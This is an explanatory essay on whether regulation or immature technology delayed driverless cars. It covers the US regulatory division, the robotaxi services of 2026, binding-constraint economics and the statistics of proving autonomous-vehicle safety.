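# Regulation or technical immaturity: what has held back driverless cars, and what that implies for rules on AI

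## Driverless cars, who regulates them, and the dispute

A driverless car drives itself on public roads, with no human responsible for the driving, either in the car or watching it live. Most driverless cars in service today are robotaxis, which passengers summon with an app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, run smaller ones. Robotaxis also carry passengers in parts of China and Japan.

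Driverless cars have arrived later than their makers predicted. In 2016 Ford, Toyota, Volvo, Tesla and Google expected self-steering cars to be widely available by 2020 and fully autonomous ones less than five years after that, according to *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Ten years on, driverless cars serve parts of some American cities, and much of the country has none. Some people say legislators and regulators have kept out cars that were good enough to drive, while others say the cars could not yet cope with ordinary roads without a human ready to take over. The dispute has drawn in people with no interest in taxis, because no other AI system has operated on its own in public for so long where a mistake can kill.

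### What counts as driverless

Much of the confusion comes from driver assistance, software that steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. Tesla sells such a system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A car using it may go a long way without a correction from its owner, but the owner still counts as the driver.

Engineers and regulators classify these systems using the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which the US Department of Transportation has adopted. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits and needs no human to take over. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody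 operates a Level 5 car.

A Level 4 car drives itself only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the system is designed and permitted to do so. A claim that a car "can drive itself" therefore means little unless it specifies where and when. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on August 4, 2026, the cars kept to city streets. The company had not yet begun driverless tests on the freeways there, which Waymo described in *From the road* (2026) as the last step before it offers freeway rides to the public. Companies usually widen the domain in stages like this, and regulators can narrow it again.

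A company normally tests its cars with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over, before running them without one. In early July 2026, Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By mid-September it had begun taking public riders in all four cities. A company can also bring safety drivers back. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, the company planned to keep testing there with a trained specialist on board.

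Robotaxi companies that take the employee out of the car still keep staff elsewhere for remote assistance. When a car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a query to a person, who answers it or suggests a path while the car continues to do the driving. The American Bar Association, the US lawyers' professional body, notes that analysts have doubted whether "self-driving" is the right word for cars that people monitor remotely and can intervene in. The doubt is reasonable, and whether the word fits depends on what the remote staff do. If someone at a desk watches one car continuously and must step in when it errs, that person is a safety driver working from another building, and the car is not driverless.

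### Who decides whether a car may drive

In the United States, the federal government regulates how cars are built, and the states regulate whether and how they may operate. This division long predates driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, the first of which took effect on January 1, 1968. They cover equipment and design, such as brakes, mirrors and the layout of the controls. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, without waiting for a government test. NHTSA can investigate cars already on the road, and defects can lead to a recall.

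Some of these standards assume a human driver, which causes problems for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Cars that keep their ordinary controls largely avoid this, and Waymo built its service on such cars. No federal standard yet tests how well an automated car behaves in traffic, so there is no national equivalent of the driving test that people take. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them, in a Bloomberg interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

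States have always licensed drivers, registered vehicles, set insurance requirements and written traffic law. They have derived from those powers the authority to allow or ban driverless cars. By March 2026 about half the country permitted them, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks*. New York and Washington, D.C., still required a human operator behind the wheel. In some other states no statute mentions driverless cars, and lawyers can argue either way about whether they are legal.

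States that allow driverless cars regulate them in different ways. California requires one permit for testing and another, the deployment permit, for offering driverless service to the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants both and can restrict them later, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Nevada limits fleet sizes. Its transportation authority approved up to 8,000 driverless cars over twelve months for Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, with at most 5,000 for Tesla and 1,000 for Waymo, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026).

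Cities often have little say over the driverless cars on their streets. In 2024 the Utilities Commission let Waymo expand in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and onto freeways, despite sharp opposition from local officials. State legislators then considered a bill that would have let localities pass their own ordinances on driverless services. A city's authority depends on its state. In early 2026, leaders in Boston and Seattle were proposing ordinances to ban the cars.

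The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration oversees how commercial trucks operate, while NHTSA remains responsible for how they are built. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, traces this split to the division of work between two House committees.

### What Congress has and has not done

A single national law could replace much of this arrangement, and members of Congress have been trying to write one since 2017. That year the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by unanimous voice vote. It would have stopped states and cities from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated cars, and let manufacturers put far more vehicles on the road that did not meet existing federal standards. The Senate's companion bill never reached a floor vote, because several senators objected to the size of those exemptions and to weak reporting requirements. A narrower attempt in 2021 ended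 when its sponsor withdrew it in committee. *Driving the Future of AV Regulations*, a 2021 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts this history and argues for federal legislation. Cruise, which was then developing robotaxis, paid for the work.

In January 2026 Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell published a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft revived the old disagreement over state powers. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the House subcommittee that some of the proposals before it were gifts to industry and would eliminate state and local protections. The bill advanced in February by 12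 votes to 11, and Dingell voted against it after withdrawing her sponsorship (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Smart Cities Dive attributed the vote to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but the legislative record reproduced in wtfvote.us' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) shows that a subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee.

A second route to a federal law was the large transportation bill that Congress must renew every few years. One House committee approved its part, the BUILD America 250 Act, in May, and the package included a federal framework for driverless trucks. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the advocacy group Transportation for America, reported that the full House had neither debated nor voted on it by November 6 and was unlikely to, with fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Congress had extended the existing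 programs only to December 11, which Obando (2026) treats as the next deadline in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. So by early November 2026 Congress had still not passed a general federal law on driverless cars, and it was unlikely to do so before the end of the year.

Unlike the United States, the European Union and Japan require a national authority to approve a new vehicle model before anyone may sell it. CSIS considers American self-certification faster and no less safe, and adds that approval before sale is poorly suited to cars whose software changes every few weeks or months. China is moving in the opposite direction from self-certification. In July 2026, a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars was going through approval, according to Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*.

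### The services at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American cities. Published counts differ mainly because the number changed so quickly in September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 on September 2, when the company began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas became the 15th on September 14, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave the same total on November 17. A count of only the cities open to everyone could be lower, since Waymo tends to open a city by invitation first. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa did not open to everyone with the app until October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) for that day.

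Fortune reported in November 2026 that these cars give more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Waymo had carried the public on freeways for about a year when the California DMV barred its driverless cars from them on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure. The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, so in mid-November all of its rides were on ordinary streets.

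Tesla's service is younger. On November 2, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it runs without a safety monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. Tesla uses its Model Y and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. At the start of December the Cybercab ran only in Austin and Dallas, and it was due in Miami on the 10th. On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor, so the total is hard to compare with Waymo's, which is above 200 million.

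Zoox also builds a car without a steering wheel. At the end of July 2026 it received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car from the federal standards, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Zoox was carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas before Waymo arrived there. Tesla did not seek an exemption for the Cybercab, and by September NHTSA was investigating whether the car meets the standards, according to Bode (2026), a severe critic of Tesla.

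### Two explanations for the wait

The case against regulation is older than any of these services. In 2016, Reason argued that driverless cars were within reach unless lawmakers and regulators got in the way. It pointed mainly to draft rules from the California DMV that would have required a steering wheel, pedals and a specially trained, licensed driver in every self-driving car. Brad Templeton, a software engineer who had consulted for Google's car project, told the magazine that such rules outlast the reasons for them: "Once you ban something, it is hard to unban it." An official who lifts a ban is blamed if something then goes wrong, but one who keeps it isn't blamed for the crashes that better cars would have prevented. Chris Urmson, who ran the Google project, complained that legislators in 23 states had introduced 53 bills in two years, and that the five states that had passed laws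 had no common definitions or licensing rules.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the claim most directly in *Biden's Skeptics Will Halt the Next Transportation Revolution* (2024). It argued that the main constraints on the technology, especially in California, had less to do with technical glitches than with regulatory hurdles. It complained of overlapping state and local agencies, and of a federal agency that investigated a handful of mishaps while nearly 41,000 people a year died in ordinary crashes. But it accepted that public safety is a legitimate concern of government, and it praised Waymo for a careful rollout. Carney (2026) shares the general view but blames the lawyers who earn their living from car accidents, in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

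Those who think the technology was immature point to the cars' mistakes. Bloomberg reported in Claims Journal that in 2026 Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, situations an ordinary driver would be expected to handle. Driverless cars have also got in the way of emergency crews. Morrison called this interference unacceptable because firefighters do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. But his position does not clearly support either side, since his agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers so that more driverless cars can reach the road.

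Engineers had raised a related worry much earlier. Kara Kockelman of the University of Texas told Reason in 2016 that Level 3 cars were too dangerous because they drive well 99 percent of the time, so their drivers get bored and stop paying attention. In a 2015 federal study, some drivers took as long as 17 seconds to regain control. She wanted manufacturers to go straight to Level 4, but most were reluctant. If she was right, a company could not reach driverless service by having customers supervise a nearly finished system. It had to build a car that never needed a driver to take over, which takes time whatever the law allows.

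People on this side argue that a company would have kept a human in the car until it trusted the software, even if no rule had required it. They can argue this without claiming that every rule was wise. Templeton disliked the Californian draft, but he made a similar point when he said that developers have to prove to their own boards and customers that their cars are safe before they prove it to a government.

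## What it means to call something the constraint

Finding fault with the rules or the cars does not show which of them held deployment back. A foolish rule can have no effect if no company has a car ready to run where it applies, and unreliable software can make no difference in a state that bans driverless cars outright.

A limit is a binding constraint at a given place and time if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would put more driverless cars on the road. If removing it would not do so, the limit may still be unwise, and it may matter later, but something else is holding deployment back now.

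The term comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which of a poor country's many problems its government should fix first, and argued against simply picking the largest. Abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing for growth if businesses had few projects worth borrowing for. Rodrik (2013) writes in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that a reform based on a wrong diagnosis gets a small response, may do unintended harm, and makes people tired of reform. A legislature that repealed a ban on driverless cars before any company had a working one could expect a similarly small response.

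### Deployment as the lowest of several ceilings

Suppose four things limit the number of driverless cars in a city: how many the law allows, how many the software can run safely, how many the company can afford, and how many the riders would keep busy. Each is a ceiling, and the lowest one decides the outcome:

cars on the road = min(law, reliability, cost, demand)

Reliability can be expressed as a number of cars because a larger fleet makes more errors. If a system makes one serious mistake every million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 20 cars will make about one serious mistake a year and 2,000 cars about a hundred. A company might accept one a year but not a hundred. Cars that often get confused also need more remote staff, so poor reliability lowers the cost ceiling as well.

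In an invented city, the law allows no driverless cars, the company could afford 300, and the software could safely run 500. Demand is high enough that it doesn't limit the number of cars.

| What changes | Law | Cost | Reliability | Cars on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 500 | 0 |
| The software improves, the ban stays | 0 | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| The ban goes | no limit | 300 | 500 | 300 |
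| The ban goes and costs fall | no limit | 600 | 500 | 500 |

The law is the binding constraint in this city, because repeal alone would add 300 cars and better software alone would add none. After repeal, cost becomes the constraint, and reliability becomes the constraint only when the company can afford more than 500 cars. Two people could therefore name different constraints for this city and both be right, if they had different years in mind.

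The example also shows why it makes little sense to assign regulation a share of the blame, such as 60 percent. Repeal adds 300 cars only because the software is already good enough to run them. If the software could not run any, both ceilings would be zero. Law and reliability would then bind jointly, and the city would get cars only if both changed. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reports two related criticisms of economists' search for a single binding constraint: it works badly when both supply and demand are lacking, and halving two constraints may sometimes do more good than removing one.

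Nevada set a numerical limit on Tesla's driverless cars, which is unusual for a legal limit. On June 5, 2026, Tesla applied to run up to 5,000 of them in Clark County. An interim order of July 27 allowed 10, according to *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026). The order restricted the cars to the Strip corridor and barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. On August 20, the state's commissioners approved the full 5,000 for Tesla's first twelve months, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026).

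The July order's cap of ten cars constrained Tesla only if it had an eleventh car ready to run on the Strip that month. Tesla had asked for 5,000, but that was a maximum for a whole year, and a company has every reason to ask for more than it can use at once. The request therefore doesn't show that the order kept 4,990 cars off the road.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun the past decade without one of its laws, so the evidence has to be indirect. Lippolis lists four signs of a binding constraint for economists: easing it is worth a lot, results change when it changes, people go out of their way to get around it, and those who depend on it least do best. For driverless cars, four more specific questions serve a similar purpose: whether cars came where the law allowed them, whether companies sought and used permissions, how long approval took, and what reasons the decision-makers recorded.

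Comparing places with open and strict laws is the nearest thing to an experiment. If cars arrived quickly in open states and stayed out of strict ones, the law probably made the difference. If they stayed out of both, something else was stopping them, at least in the open states. Some states were open very early. Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, reviewed international, federal and state law and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. Nevada required special registration for the car and its operator, but neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, did not. A ban therefore cannot explain why Arizona had no driverless taxis in 2013. As Rodrik puts it, "a constant cannot explain a change." If a state's law stayed the same while the cars went from absent to present, something else caused their arrival.

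This comparison cannot show that strict laws elsewhere did no harm. Once a car works, strict laws may be the only thing keeping it out of some states. Companies also choose cities for their weather, streets and paying customers, and may have preferred some open states for those reasons. It is also not always clear which states were open. Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, said that a state supportive of automated driving may well conclude that its existing laws already allow it, while a resistant state will probably conclude the opposite. A place can also allow testing but not commercial service. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most European Union members allowed tests, but only Germany and France allowed companies to offer transport services with the cars.

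Applications and permits give more direct evidence, since a permit requirement is unlikely to be holding a company back if it hasn't applied for the permit or doesn't use the one it has. Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, and only 562 since 2016, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The DMV confirmed that Tesla had not applied for anything beyond the basic permit, which requires a safety driver, so California had not refused it permission to run driverless cars. The 562 miles do not measure how much Tesla learned from driving, however, because California does not count miles driven with driver assistance.

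Permit totals are harder to interpret. In early 2025, 31 companies in California could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could offer a commercial service, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*. The smaller numbers at later stages may mean that few companies were ready or that the DMV was hard to satisfy. Telling which would require records of refusals, withdrawn applications and unused permits. Even those records would miss any company that didn't apply because it expected a refusal.

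An approval can explain no more delay than the time it took. In Nevada, 76 days passed between Tesla's application and the August vote, far too short a time to account for a decade of missed forecasts. But the length of the wait depends on which steps are counted. More steps followed the vote. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry said that staff would issue the permits only after verifying that the companies had met conditions on such things as inspections and insurance, and service at the airport needed a separate authorization from the county. Counting from the application also leaves out the months that a company spends gathering evidence beforehand. A careful company would have done some of that work anyway, so only the rest is attributable to the rule. On the other hand, a company can apply before its cars are ready, and then part of the wait does not delay it.

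The reasons that regulators and companies put on record can show what caused a decision. A regulator's order may cite a crash, an incomplete application or a statute that left it no choice, and a company may tell its investors whether it is waiting for software or for a permit. These statements deserve the most weight when they are awkward for the person making them, because a company would rather blame a permit than its product, and an official would rather cite safety than political pressure. But even an honest reason explains only that decision. If the regulator had approved the cars, they might still have stayed in the depot because they cost too much to run.

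The answers are most informative together. If the law allows driverless operation and a company has the permit but still keeps a safety driver in the car, a legal barrier is probably not the reason.

### What can mislead

When driverless cars appear in a state a year after it passes a law on them, the law may have passed because the cars were nearly ready. Legislators have little reason to take up a technology that is nowhere near working, and a company about to launch has the strongest reason to ask them for a statute. Smith also pointed out that Nevada, Florida and California, which the press reported had legalized automated cars, had mainly regulated something that was probably legal already. Companies gained certainty, which has some value when they are about to spend a lot of money. Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat* records Smith's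 later comment that rules become more onerous once a state adopts a specific framework. The number of states with driverless-car laws is therefore a poor measure of how many allowed the cars.

The opposite mistake is to overlook rules that discourage development before they are ever applied. Legally Sociable's *A summary* (2013) quotes Smith as writing that existing law probably did not prohibit automated vehicles but "may nonetheless discourage their introduction or complicate their operation." A company that foresees years of hearings may put its money elsewhere. It then has no finished car, files no application and receives no refusal, so all four tests seem to show that the technology was immature, even though an expected rule caused the immaturity. This is hard to rule out, because the evidence would be cars that nobody built. But if it happened, we would expect companies to have cut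 their spending and testing where rules looked threatening, or moved them elsewhere.

Fear of lawsuits is easy to mistake for technical caution, since in both cases the company keeps a driver in the car and talks about safety. How to classify it depends on whether governments, courts and consumers would expect an automated car to drive as well as a reasonable human or better, a question that Smith raised in 2013 and could not answer. If a car crashes half as often as human drivers do, but juries award so much against a machine that no service can cover its costs, liability law is keeping a good car off the road. If juries apply the ordinary rules and damages are high because the car crashes often, the constraint is the car's reliability.

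Suspensions are hard to fit into the definition. When a regulator stops a service because its cars failed, lifting the order might put them back on the road the same day, so the order counts as binding, but a better car would not have prompted it. Hausmann and colleagues handle such cases by first finding what directly limits growth and then looking for what causes that limit. On that approach the order is the immediate constraint and the failure is its cause, and an account that mentions only one of them is misleading. The company's conduct can help to show how much the order mattered. Fortune reported that Waymo's pause on freeway rides in November 2026 was nationwide, so it went further than California's order required.

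### Do restrictions slow the learning that makes cars reliable?

The model treats reliability as something that engineers deliver separately from the law. Critics of regulation can fairly object that the two are connected. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains how. The software improves largely by meeting varied roads, weather and situations, but developers at the time had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so the miles accumulated slowly. If the cars were in wide use, they would drive more, learn faster and become safer sooner. A law that keeps cars off the road this year would then also hold down the reliability ceiling in later years, and a test that asks only about deployment now would miss the damage. (RAND discloses that the spouse of one of the two researchers had worked on Google's car project and co-founded Nuro, a company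 that develops automated vehicles. It says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

The framework of Hausmann and colleagues allows for this. In their equation, the gain from easing one distortion is the direct effect plus the sum of the effects on all other distortions, and that sum can be positive or negative. Faster learning would be a positive indirect effect. RAND describes a negative one, in which a backlash against a crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry.

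In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also describe a slow loop between driving and improvement. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games in a few hours by playing against itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. For cars this took more than two decades, because safety considerations limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation often enforces such limits in high-stakes uses of AI. But a company afraid of killing someone would expand in small steps even without regulation, so their account can explain the slow learning without the law being the cause.

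The objection also assumes that the law prevented driving that would otherwise have taken place, because only then could the law have slowed learning. If a company's software could not yet run without a human, repealing a ban on driverless service would have added no driverless cars and so no extra miles to learn from. For the years before the software could do so, the objection applies only if the law restricted testing with a safety driver.

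Testing with a safety driver was legal in California for companies with a permit. They drove about 500,000 such miles in the 2017 reporting year and more than 2 million in the next, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019). The total fell by about 800,000 miles in 2020, to just under 2 million (CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021)). By 2023 it had reached 5,801,069 miles, nearly twelve times the 2017 figure, and companies drove another 3,267,792 test miles with no driver, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Tesla held the same basic permit as the companies driving these miles, so a lack of permission does not explain why it drove so few.

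Test mileage is a rough guide to learning. California's combined total fell by half in 2024, to 4,498,066 miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and was back above 9 million in 2025. The fall does not necessarily mean that companies drove less. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports exclude simulation, private roads, other states and anything done under a deployment permit, so a company's miles drop out of the count when it moves from testing to commercial service.

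The objection is stronger for driving without a human driver in the car. Commercial service produces far more of those miles than testing does, and Waymo's driverless total, above 200 million miles, is far larger than any year of Californian tests. Some problems also appear only in fleets of empty cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a night when Waymo's cars crowded into a lot reserved for idling and honked at one another incessantly. A few test cars with employees on board would probably never have revealed that problem.

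A legal requirement for a safety driver therefore harms learning most once the car no longer needs one. Until then, the company would pay for the driver anyway. Afterwards, the rule adds the driver's wage to the cost of every mile and prevents the company from gaining experience of running cars without a safety driver, unless it can do so in another state. Even then, it may not learn everything it needs, because driving in Phoenix does not prepare a car for a New York winter.

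## How reliability is measured and where it still falls short

A faultless hour in a self-driving car is weak evidence that the car doesn't need a driver. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. A passenger on a 20-mile demonstration has a 99.8 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month has to take over about once every ten months, and may well say that the car drives itself. If the owner catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the car crashes once every million miles.

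Human drivers in four of the cities where Waymo operates have 4.06 crashes per million miles of the kind people usually report to the police, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The supervised car in the example crashes about a quarter as often. Without the owner's supervision, the same software crashes 100 times per million miles, about 25 times as often as human drivers. A passenger on a demonstration would notice hardly any of the improvement the company has to make before the unsupervised car can match them.

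In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car crashed 2.5 seconds after a failure of this kind. Tiny rounding errors in its software registered as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut down. The car then hit a road divider and a traffic sign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. An alert driver at the wheel might have prevented the crash, leaving only a log entry for the shutdown.

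California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software failed or the safety driver had to take over. Miles per disengagement is a flawed measure of reliability because a nervous safety driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, and there are fewer reasons to take over in quiet suburbs than in a city centre. The state's DMV dropped these reports in the rules it issued on April 28, 2026. It now asks for total mileage, system failures, hard braking in test cars, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away, on the spot or remotely. An immobilization is roughly what happens instead of a disengagement when nobody is on board to take over and the car manages to stop.

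### Twelve years from supervised to driverless freeways

By 2013 Google's cars could drive on freeways while an employee supervised, but the public could not buy a driverless freeway ride from Waymo until November 2025 (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*). Waymo had a strong commercial reason to start earlier, because avoiding freeways could make its trips much slower. In May 2023 a YouTuber raced a Waymo against a Tesla over 21 miles of greater Phoenix. The Tesla, whose driver remained responsible for it, took Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes. The Waymo used ordinary streets and took nearly 55. Regulation does not explain the whole delay, since California's regulators had approved freeway service in 2024.

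Lee points out that freeways are in many ways simpler than city streets. A car is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated four-way intersections, and mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance. Many developers started on freeways for that reason. Lee considers a supervised freeway system fairly easy to build, but a driverless one very hard.

Speed accounts for much of the difference. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 95 feet every second and carries nearly seven times the energy it has at 25, so it has less time to recover from a mistake and does more damage if it crashes. Stopping safely is also harder on a freeway. A driverless car that cannot continue has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. A badly chosen stop on a city street mostly holds up traffic, but on a freeway the cars behind may hit the stopped car at full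 speed, and there may be no shoulder to pull onto.

Most freeway miles are also uneventful, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before it encounters enough wrecks, loose mattresses and closed lanes to learn from them. In 2013 the employee behind the wheel could deal with these hazards, but a driverless car's software has to handle them itself, including ones its engineers have never seen.

### How many miles would be enough

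*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. The report begins with the easiest case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test.

If cars kill people at a rate of F per mile, the chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). The company wants to rule out a death rate higher than that of human drivers. It can do so with 95 percent confidence once it has driven so far that cars with the human rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of avoiding a death:

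e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / F

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate was lower. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, Google's whole fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

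That test only shows that the cars are no worse than people, and showing that they are somewhat better takes far longer. Suppose they really kill 20 percent fewer people per mile. Over 275 million miles the averages would be 3 deaths for human drivers and 2.4 for the cars, and nobody could tell the two apart from one fleet's record. Over 5 billion miles the averages are about 54 and 43. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, here between six and seven, so a gap of 11 starts to stand out. Even then, the test would miss the improvement half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles. With H for the human rate and λ for the cars' rate, the formula is:

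n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two numbers in the formula come from the chosen confidence of 95 percent and the chosen 80 percent chance of detection. The distance rises steeply as the two rates get closer, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between them. An improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same tests need fewer miles:

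| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

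Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended supplementing test-driving with simulation, staged scenarios and pilot services, and adopting rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers cannot expect formal proofs of safety either, because the behaviour of such complex AI systems depends on both their training data and the data they receive on the road. Retraining a model for a new task changes its behaviour, so earlier proofs or tests no longer apply.

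In place of proof, Waymo offers a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that a given version of the system carries no unreasonable risk. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all of the crashes, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent. Those are good results, but humans had caused every crash in the set, so a study like this cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

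Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must drive an ordinary-sized car 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit to test without one. Human drivers average about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance, so the requirement can screen out a very poor system but cannot provide statistical proof that a good one is safe. A state that required proof of fewer deaths before launch would effectively ban driverless cars.

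### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is about as far as Kalra and Paddock's first calculation requires, and Waymo got there mainly by carrying passengers. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but that figure is based on very few events. Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

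The comparison depends on the quality of its human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. For Waymo's own crashes, they use the reports the company must file with NHTSA and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

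Two adjustments affect the comparison. First, people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters, and crashes that set off an airbag, for which the researchers make no such correction, also fell by 82 percent. Second, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would therefore make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

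The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. It is the right comparison for judging what happens when a Waymo replaces an average driver, but a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this by including a comparison with newer cars, though it does not separate out sober drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than those of recent model years.

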